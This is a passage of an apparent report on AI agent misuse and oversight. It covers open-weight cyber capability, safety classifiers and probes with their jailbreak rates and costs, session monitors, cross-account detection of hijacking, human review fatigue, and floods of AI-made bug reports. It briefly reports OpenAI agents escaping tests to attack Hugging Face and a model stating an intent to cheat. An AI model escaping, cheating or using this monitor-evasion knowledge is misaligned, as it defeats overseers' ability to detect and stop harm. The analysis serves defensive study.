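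AISI's estimate suggests a longer warning period. If open models match today's best closed ones in 4 to 7 months, defenders who can use the closed models have about that long to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic gave trusted defenders Mythos Preview for this purpose, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. However, AISI based its estimate on only two open models and doesn't know whether the gap will stay the same.

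### Defenders use the same models

After OpenAI's agents attacked its systems in July, Hugging Face examined more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Its staff first tried using closed models through paid services. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, as saying the safeguards "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking". He also said the closed models were slower and more expensive.

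Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords and keys inside the company. The company now advises defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

Accounts differ on whether GLM-5.2 helped contain the attack. Jernite said it helped the company do so very quickly, but EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says it was used in a review after the security team had contained the intrusion. Either way, the lack of refusals that worried SaferAI was useful to Hugging Face, the victim. Verified access to a closed model might have solved the same problem, but only if the company had arranged it in advance.

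Open models can also make routine security work cheaper. The security company Semgrep had several models look for one kind of access-control flaw in software. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, compared with 32% for Anthropic's coding agent, and cost about 17 cents per flaw found. But according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, such results don't show that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at writing exploits or carrying out whole attacks. A volunteer who couldn't afford a $500 search could still benefit from a cheaper one that covered only one kind of flaw.

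Open weights are also useful outside security. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company. A business can rely on a version that the model's developer can't change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires access to the parameters.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up another model in the middle of an attack, but most hospitals have no such staff. Delangue's argument is much stronger when a mail provider or software company fixes something for all its customers, while Papadatos's is stronger when each victim has to make the repair alone.

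### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Some protection might remain after a model is downloaded if the developer never trained it on dangerous material. The developer could remove from the training data documents that would help someone make a biological weapon. If a user then trained the model not to refuse, it would still lack that knowledge. To add it, the user would have to find suitable material and train the model on it.

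Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is more promising for biology than for hacking. A model can be very useful to most people without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, although some medical researchers would find it less useful. Hacking relies on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Repairing a flaw in a program requires understanding what the program does wrong, which an attacker also needs to know. Removing all this material would probably make a model poor at coding.

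Some training focuses on hacking. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practice cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. A developer could skip this training, but the model would then be less useful to defenders too.

Agents can also look up what they don't know. The worm's small model had little specialist knowledge, but the program around it made up for much of this by supplying guidance and public security notices. Filtering is therefore likely to work best for knowledge that is hard to find, or hard to use without training in the field.

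### How well test results predict damage

Some successes on these tests would not carry over to real targets. In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that researchers had deliberately put into open-source programs. According to a review, code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Memorizing the original program may reveal a flaw that was added later, but it doesn't give an attacker the same help in finding an unknown flaw in the original.

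Sometimes the memory only supported an answer the model had already found, so this doesn't mean that 80% of the successes were false. In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but the model repeatedly reproduced it anyway.

Someone also has to check whether each possible flaw is real. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper behind CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, in which people checked 759 program crashes and confirmed nine new flaws, or about one flaw per 84 crashes. If each crash took half an hour to check, a figure invented for illustration, each confirmed flaw would take 42 hours of checking, which could easily cost more than the search. Agents may take over some of this work, but a price per crash would still greatly understate the cost of finding a confirmed flaw.

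AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and a run doesn't lose points for setting off an alarm. In a real company, a model that tries hundreds of approaches may lose access before it finds one that works. So success on these networks is better evidence of what a model could do to a neglected system than to a well-defended one.

Tests can also underestimate what an attacker could do. AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance. AttackPilot completed all of its tasks in an environment where another agent completed about a quarter, so a poor result may reflect the program around a model as much as the model itself.

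The worm experiment and AISI's tests measured what the agent could do alone, which may be quite different from how much it would help a criminal who already has other tools. An uplift trial, like Anthropic's on biological weapons, would measure that help more directly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists such trials as one of three main ways to test for misuse, along with automated tests and expert red-teaming.

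Cheap attacks may remain a threat even if they work far less often on real networks than in the laboratory. Suppose an attack costs $1.19 per run, like the DeepSeek runs, and works on 30% of test networks but only 0.3% of real ones. The average cost of a success would rise from about $4 to about $400. Many criminals would pay that for access to a small business's unmonitored network, as long as the failed attempts didn't get them caught.

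## Monitoring of deployed agents: methods, costs and errors

When an agent runs on a company's servers, the company can check what it is doing and stop it. Developers use classifiers to screen each exchange as it happens, other models to review longer stretches of an agent's work, and analysts to look for accounts that seem to be working together. People investigate the most serious alerts and decide whether to close an account or tell the authorities. Developers cannot monitor or stop a model in these ways if somebody has downloaded it and runs it privately.

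### Checking each exchange

A blocking classifier can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it, so it can prevent harm that slower layers of monitoring would only detect later. But it uses computing power on every request and sometimes blocks harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first weapons classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations. The paper reports that this increase was not statistically significant.

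*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. It starts with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers at each token and averages the result over recent tokens, so one odd word doesn't stop an answer. The model already computes these numbers as it writes, so the probe adds very little. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion.

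If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. In a trial on real traffic to Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

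The researchers compared four designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
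| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is too large to doubt, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Testers found one serious weakness in the newest design in about 198,000 attempts. If it had been no better than the older design, they would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. More reassuringly, nobody in the 1,700 hours of testing found a single method that worked on all eight questions.

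Cybersecurity requests are harder to screen than weapons requests because so many of them have legitimate purposes. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups, and even the prohibited group includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection tools. For borderline requests, Anthropic sets a "safety margin", so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that the classifiers would block more harmless requests.

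### Following an agent through a session

Suppose an agent opens a folder of customer invoices, packs them into one file and uploads the file to an outside server. Each step is routine. The user may have asked for a backup, or the server's address may have come from a web page the agent read earlier. A classifier that sees only the upload can't distinguish these cases, but a reviewer that reads the whole session can check who asked for the upload and where the address came from. It can also detect harm that nobody asked for, such as an agent deleting files after the user told it to ask first.

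OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind, built to catch misbehavior by the company's own models. The system also begins with probes, which OpenAI tunes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If something looks wrong, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

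For sensitive work, the system also compares the transcript with network records before alerting a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. This helps because a transcript may not show everything a program did after the agent started it.

The reviewer has more evidence when the model reasons in writing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that does not. Customers who turn off reasoning to save money leave the reviewer with only the agent's actions to check.

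Reviewing a session takes time. OpenAI runs the reviewer at the end of each turn on its most advanced training runs and its employees' coding work, and is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent can upload many invoices in half an hour, so session review is better at limiting damage than at preventing it.

Long sessions also give a classifier more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of calls and each session has 50 calls, up to 2.5% of sessions will have at least one false alarm. The share would probably be lower, because false alarms tend to cluster in sessions on sensitive subjects.

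### Patterns across accounts

Providers can detect some misuse only by comparing many sessions. The Brexit botnet posted about five tweets per account. Five political posts from one person would look normal, but thousands of accounts that opened in the same week, paid in the same way and wrote about the same subject would look suspicious. Comparing accounts could also uncover the invoice scam described earlier, in which each request resembles ordinary office work.

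The same method can reveal hijacking. If the same hidden passage appears in the sessions of hundreds of unrelated users, an outsider, rather than the users, probably planted it somewhere that agents visit. The provider can then block the passage for everyone.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a related problem, in which outsiders use a model's answers to train another model that lacks its safeguards. A single request for coding help looks the same whether the customer wants the code or the training data, so OpenAI combines its classifiers with investigations into coordinated attempts. In the company's automated tests, attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests don't measure how often investigators find a coordinated group.

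A single person who causes harm in one session leaves no pattern across users or sessions. Detecting such patterns also requires the provider to keep records long enough to compare them, which some customers don't allow.

### Human investigation and false alarms

A human investigator can find out things that aren't in any transcript, for example by asking a company whether it authorized a security test. But people are slow, and most alerts are likely to be false alarms.

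If m is the share of sessions that are malicious, t the share of those that a classifier catches, and f the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are real = mt / (mt + (1 − m)f)

Suppose a service has 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second check keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones.

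| Stage | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| After the classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

Harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one, so 99 of every 100 alerts are wrong, even though the classifier sounds accurate. If an investigator needs ten minutes per alert, reading them all would take about 210 people working eight hours a day. After the second check, four people would be enough, but nine or ten more malicious sessions would get through.

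A second check helps far less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as is also true when one agent checks another. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why the probe and classifier worked well together. A second check that covers the whole session should also correct errors that come from checking only one exchange.

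A provider also needs to know what its first check misses. OpenAI's reviewer examines a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, partly because OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. In the example, a 5% sample would contain 500,000 sessions a day and include one of the missed malicious sessions about every four days. If the second check wrongly flagged 0.1% of the sample, it would add 500 false alarms a day, more than the 186 alerts from the main route. Random checks are therefore much easier to run on a company's own agents than on a mass-market product.

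### Bans and reports to the authorities

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access. How much a ban hurts a criminal depends on the cost of a new account. The hypothetical fraud described earlier makes 2.5 cents per attempt at the lower token price. If a new account costs 10 cents, bans make the fraud unprofitable only when the average account lasts fewer than four attempts. If a new account costs $5, perhaps because it requires a verified phone number and payment card, the limit is 200 attempts. So a provider that makes accounts harder to open can take longer to detect misuse and still make the fraud unprofitable.

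A mistaken ban can seriously harm a business that depends on its agent, so it makes sense to have a person review the evidence and to allow appeals. Banning the user is also the wrong response to a hijacked agent, because the user is the victim.

Police can do things that a provider can't, such as arrest a suspect or have a bank account frozen. But the incident-reporting rules in the EU and California cover serious failures of AI systems and don't require a developer to report every customer it suspects of fraud. US law does require online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material. For most other crimes, providers generally decide whether to report. Police are unlikely to pursue a single $500 fraud committed from another country, so a report is probably most useful when the provider has already linked many attempts together.

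### What monitoring costs on a cheap model

The table shows how much the monitor from the earlier example, which costs $0.10 per million tokens, adds to the price of three models. The last column assumes that a nearly free probe selects 5.5% of the traffic for the monitor, the share in Anthropic's trial.

| Price of the model per million tokens | Monitor reads everything | Monitor reads 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
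| $10 | 1% | 0.06% |
| $0.40 | 25% | 1.4% |
| $0.10 | 100% | 5.5% |

Screening makes monitoring affordable even on the cheapest model, as long as the monitor is cheap too. At list prices, Haiku 4.5 costs ten times as much per input token as Haiku 5.5, so using Haiku 4.5 to read 5.5% of Haiku 5.5's traffic would add 55% to the input price. Anthropic presumably needs a cheaper classifier for Haiku 5.5.

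Reviewing whole sessions costs more. OpenAI estimates that its system adds 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If prices roughly follow computing costs, monitoring a model priced at $8 per million tokens would add $1.60 per million tokens. Using the same reviewer on a model priced at $0.10 would cost 16 times as much as the model itself. A developer could use a smaller reviewer for its cheap models or review fewer sessions, but either would probably miss more.

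Human review does not get cheaper when token prices fall. In the example with two checks, investigators spend about 31 hours a day on alerts, which would cost around $1,900 at $60 an hour. If each session were the three-page reading task, 10 million sessions would bring in about $23,000 on Haiku 5.5 and $1.85 million on Fable 5.2. The investigators' work would cost 8% of the revenue on Haiku and 0.1% on Fable.

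### What OpenAI monitors and who has checked

In its account of 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings". Coverage is more complete inside the company, where OpenAI monitors every use that involves tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that monitors track all activity by the most advanced research models, and that the system alerts security staff and pauses the work if a model reaches the internet.

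OpenAI sets its monitoring coverage by model capability. It monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. A small model could fall below both thresholds even if many people use it. It is also unclear how much of outside customers' use "most" includes. In October, Diario TI described the system as covering only part of external use, with some adjustments.

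Gaps in coverage can matter more than a monitor's accuracy. The July attack on Hugging Face began in tests where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped. Diario TI points out that no independent party has published a check of this result. OpenAI also designed the replay after it knew what had happened, so the monitors might do worse on an unfamiliar incident.

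OpenAI's ability to stop an agent also differs between internal and external use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that can halt a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all the jobs that depend on it. Separate systems for models that serve customers can take down a whole deployment. Taking down a popular model would interrupt every customer using it, so OpenAI would have good reason to hesitate.

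METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. OpenAI says outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse, EconoTimes reports. These tests can find weaknesses in safeguards, but they don't show how much customer traffic OpenAI monitors or how many of its alerts are false.

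In November, OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at both alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). But OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the initial assessments focus on training and internal use. OpenAI's claims about monitoring outside customers will therefore probably remain unchecked for longer.

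Some researchers also think the assessors have too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

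Three outside organizations, AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, have also tested Anthropic's classifiers by attacking versions of them. Anthropic itself measured the published refusal rates and computing overhead.

### Privacy and customers who want no records kept

Monitoring means that software, and sometimes a person, reads what users write. If an agent has access to an inbox, monitoring also exposes messages from people who never agreed to the provider's terms. More accurate monitoring protects privacy because investigators read fewer harmless sessions. In the example above, they would read about 100 a day with the second check and 10,000 without it.

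Some businesses, such as hospitals and law firms, may want the provider to agree to delete their data as soon as the agent has finished. A blocking classifier can still work under such a zero-retention agreement, and so can a reviewer that reads the session as it happens. But the provider loses most of its ability to compare accounts or to investigate a complaint a week later.

One compromise is to keep only the sessions that a classifier flags. In the example, this would let the provider delete 99.9% of sessions. But if a scam were made up of harmless-looking requests, most of its sessions would be deleted too. Another option is for the customer to keep the records and hand over the relevant ones after a serious alert. This is reasonable for a well-known hospital but much less so for a company that might be a front for fraud. Providers could limit zero retention to customers they have vetted,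 but this would give small businesses and individuals less privacy than large businesses.

### Blocked defenders

A classifier's average false-alarm rate can be low even when its rate for one group of users is high. Suppose 1% of a service's sessions involve security work, and its classifier wrongly blocks 5% of those sessions and no others. The average false-alarm rate would be 0.05%, the same as the refusal rate in Anthropic's trial, but a security team that ran 20 sessions a day would have about one wrongly blocked every day.

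Anthropic doesn't intend its classifiers for Fable 5 to block log analysis or incident response. In July, the safeguards on closed models hindered Hugging Face in this kind of work. Verified access and rerouting to a weaker model can both reduce the problem.

How cautious a classifier should be depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a more cautious setting raises the share of malicious sessions caught from 95% to 98% and the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. If 100 of a provider's 10 million daily sessions are malicious, the change would stop three more malicious sessions a day and block about 20,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the three sessions might help someone build a biological weapon, but not if they were attempts to send spam.

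### Users behind other companies

Developers often sell their models through other businesses. OpenAI, for example, offers its frontier models on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform where companies build their own agents. The developer may then see thousands of users as a single business customer.

Suppose a travel app has 50,000 users and one of them uses the app's agent for fraud. If all requests arrive under the app's name, the model's developer can only cut off all 50,000 users or leave the fraudster alone. If the app attached a random but consistent code to each user's requests, the developer could link one user's sessions and block that user without learning anyone's name. This depends on the app's cooperation, and a reseller that earns money on each token has some reason not to investigate its users closely.

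Companies between the developer and the user can also monitor agents. They may know things the developer doesn't, such as how a user paid, and OpenAI provides them with moderation tools. However, they can't use probes unless they run the model themselves, because probes read the model's internal activations.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require businesses that host models or offer them to end users to secure the systems they control. This would help against break-ins, but governments would have to go further to make these businesses look for misuse and pass on warnings.

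### Attackers who change providers

A criminal who loses an account with one provider can switch to another provider or download an open-weight model, so monitoring by a single provider may move some crime elsewhere instead of stopping it. Monitoring can still be worthwhile, because the criminal loses time and may end up with a less capable model. But the benefit is small if a provider that doesn't monitor its users offers an equally good model.

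Providers can reduce this problem by sharing what they find. OpenAI has published lessons from its work against distillation so that other companies can use them. Anthropic drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, partly so that developers and governments could describe a threat in the same terms. Attack methods are the easiest findings to share. A planted passage that hijacks one company's agents may work on another's, and a provider can circulate the text without identifying any user.

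Sharing the names of suspects is riskier. In the example, 54% of the alerts that reach an investigator are false. If the provider automatically shared the names from all of them, about 100 innocent users a day could lose access to every major model because of one company's mistakes. Providers should share names only after a person has confirmed the misuse, and should send corrections when a ban turns out to be wrong. Waiting for confirmation gives a criminal more time to open another account, but other providers can look for the same method in the meantime.

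## Usage data: how much agent work people check

Supervising a cheap agent can cost far more than running it. If a person's time costs $60 an hour, a five-second look at one step costs about 8 cents, roughly 36 times the price of running the earlier three-page reading task on Haiku 5.5. If people respond by checking a smaller share of what agents do, human attention becomes the scarcest safeguard. Records of how people use agents, mostly in programming, provide a partial test of this argument.

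### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked for the user's permission before each action, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

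Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks these users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 32% of them, the user supplied technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

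Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a person to watch. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

Anthropic also used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its API. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are often harder to spot. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but at ten million calls a day that would be 80,000 such actions a day.

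Other model developers have published few comparable figures. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines usage records with data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but it too studies Claude Code.

### Does approval mean checking?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% of them were bad.

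An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The table is calculated from the published totals.

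| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing as a second check.

The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users could get worse in the same way, since they spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to Anthropic.

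The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. These problems could make the gap larger or smaller but probably wouldn't reverse it.

The experiment used obvious dangers, which a classifier is well suited to catch, but only the user may know that a folder contains the last copy of something. Apollo Research designed a separate test with deliberately difficult attacks, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had improved it.

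Without a classifier, many users would run agents with no check. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests.

### What the logs leave out

A log records that a user clicked "approve", but not whether the user read the request. It also usually ends with the session, so a session can look successful even if the agent copied a password into a file that the user published a week later.

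Anthropic can't reliably link separate API calls into one session, or see whether a customer's staff check the results. It also can't always tell real actions from tests, and suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security evaluations.

Programming work is easier to track after the session ends, because companies keep records of what happens to the code. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the main program.

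### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out to use AI to double its output of pull requests. The company put no limit on token spending. Output per developer reached about twice its earlier level only in April 2026, ten months after the company set the target.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
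|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The 2.09-fold increase in output per developer includes the effects of company-wide changes. The researchers' main estimate for AI use itself is a 1.46-fold increase, and they regard the company as an unusually favorable case.

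Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. People did more reviewing than before but didn't keep up. Of every 100 pull requests before the target, 39 had a written human comment and 11 had no human review. In April 2026, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 before, of which about 65 had a written human comment and about 99 had no human review.

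Around half of all pull requests got a human approval without a comment, before and after. But the typical reviewer's silent approvals doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month, which suggests they were giving each change less attention. Some of the silent reviewers may still have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

These agents weren't especially cheap. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code tokens, or about $19 per pull request. At $60 an hour, that would pay for about 19 minutes of a reviewer's time. With a much cheaper agent, review would make up most of the cost.

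The merge rate, the share of pull requests the company accepted, fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. If weaker review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, that share should have risen.

But a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of writing a fix. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

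Suppose the share of changes with a hidden security flaw rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. With 3.1 times as many changes, the company would have about nine times as many flaws, but the revert rate would stay the same until someone found them. A flat revert rate could also mean that the automated reviewers caught everything people used to catch and quality held.

Other data show pressure on reviewers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose 91% and bug counts 9%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in open-source AI projects reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per line of code fell for both kinds.

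Programmers disagree about whether this is a problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that wants people to stay accountable at every step and another that sees human review as the bottleneck. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

### Bug reports that volunteers have to read

A company can slow down its own agents when its reviewers fall behind, but free software maintainers can't control how many reports strangers send them.

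One example is curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. The project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019, and for years more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025, the share fell below 5% as people submitted plausible reports that AI had made up. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the problem in a series of blog posts that includes *The pressure*.

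By April, made-up reports were no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, although almost every report now involved AI. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend.

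Twice as many reports with three times the share of real flaws means about six times as many real flaws to deal with. For each one, the team has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning. Better agents therefore gave the maintainers more work, and Stenberg was soon spending almost all his days on security reports, which were arriving more than once a day.

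The reports do make curl safer, and almost all the recent flaws have been low or medium severity. But criminals can use the same tools to find flaws before the project fixes them or users install the update.

### Papers that cost less to write than to review

Academic conferences also depend on unpaid reviewers. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of $2.33 to generate a paper with GPT-4o and estimates that submitting it automatically would add less than a dollar. The paper argues that someone could flood a conference with bad papers to help a few good ones get in.

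The idea relies on conferences accepting a steady share of submissions. If a conference accepts a share α of all papers and rejects all the generated ones, the acceptance rate for human papers becomes:

α × (1 + generated papers / human papers)

Suppose a conference gets 10,000 human papers and accepts 25% of submissions. Adding 2,000 generated papers would cost up to $6,660 and raise the acceptance rate for the human ones to 30%. If each generated paper needed three reviews of three hours each, reviewers would lose 18,000 hours.

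This argument is about an attack that could happen. The researchers tested the process once, with a paper that they promptly withdrew. They report that submissions to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, grew from about 6,700 in 2019 to over 30,000 in 2025, but that doesn't show how many of the papers came from agents.

The attack is also inefficient. In the example, an author with ten papers would gain only half an acceptance on average, at about $13,000 per extra acceptance, and other authors would get nearly all the benefit. Reusing the rejected papers at other conferences would lower the cost. A simpler risk is that many people submit generated papers hoping to get them accepted, which would take up just as much of the reviewers' time.

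### Fees, limits and automated screening

Charging for each submission would put some of the cost back on the sender. Stenberg rejected this for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

A small fee might not have stopped the made-up reports. curl paid over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. Someone with a 1% chance of being right could expect $11.50 per report, so a $5 fee would still have left a profit. Ending the rewards removed that profit. Reports dropped at first, but curl had also moved to a different reporting site. A large number of good reports later arrived without any rewards. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and saw no similar surge in 2025, so money was probably not the whole cause.

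A fee could work better at a conference. Charging $50 per paper would add $100,000 to the cost of submitting 2,000 generated papers, but it would also burden researchers with little funding. Charging only for an author's third and later papers would be fairer, if the conference could stop people from using false names.

The same problem weakens bans and per-person limits. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that curl tried banning people who used AI, but those people could open new accounts the next day. curl also asked people submitting reports to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it.

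A limit that applies to everyone is harder to evade. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, as announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team had feared a flood of reports when it reopened, but only seven arrived that week, one of which described a real flaw, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. But if reports would otherwise have kept arriving once a day and 15% were real, the break left the team without about five real findings for up to a month.

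The project later tried to reduce the work each report takes. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90% of past submissions were below high severity. Other programmers can now help with these flaws, but attackers can also read about them before they are fixed.

Of these remedies, only automated screening gets cheaper as agents do. It would have helped curl most in 2025, when more than 19 in 20 reports were wrong. It helps less when reports describe real flaws, because someone still has to decide how to fix each one and take responsibility for the result. Agents can draft the fixes too, but maintainers then have more pull requests to review.

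## Case reports of misuse and accidents

Most of the detailed case reports on agents come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. At that time, Anthropic's newest small model cost ten times as much per input token as Haiku 5.5 does, so these cases don't reflect the effects of the latest price cuts.

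### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

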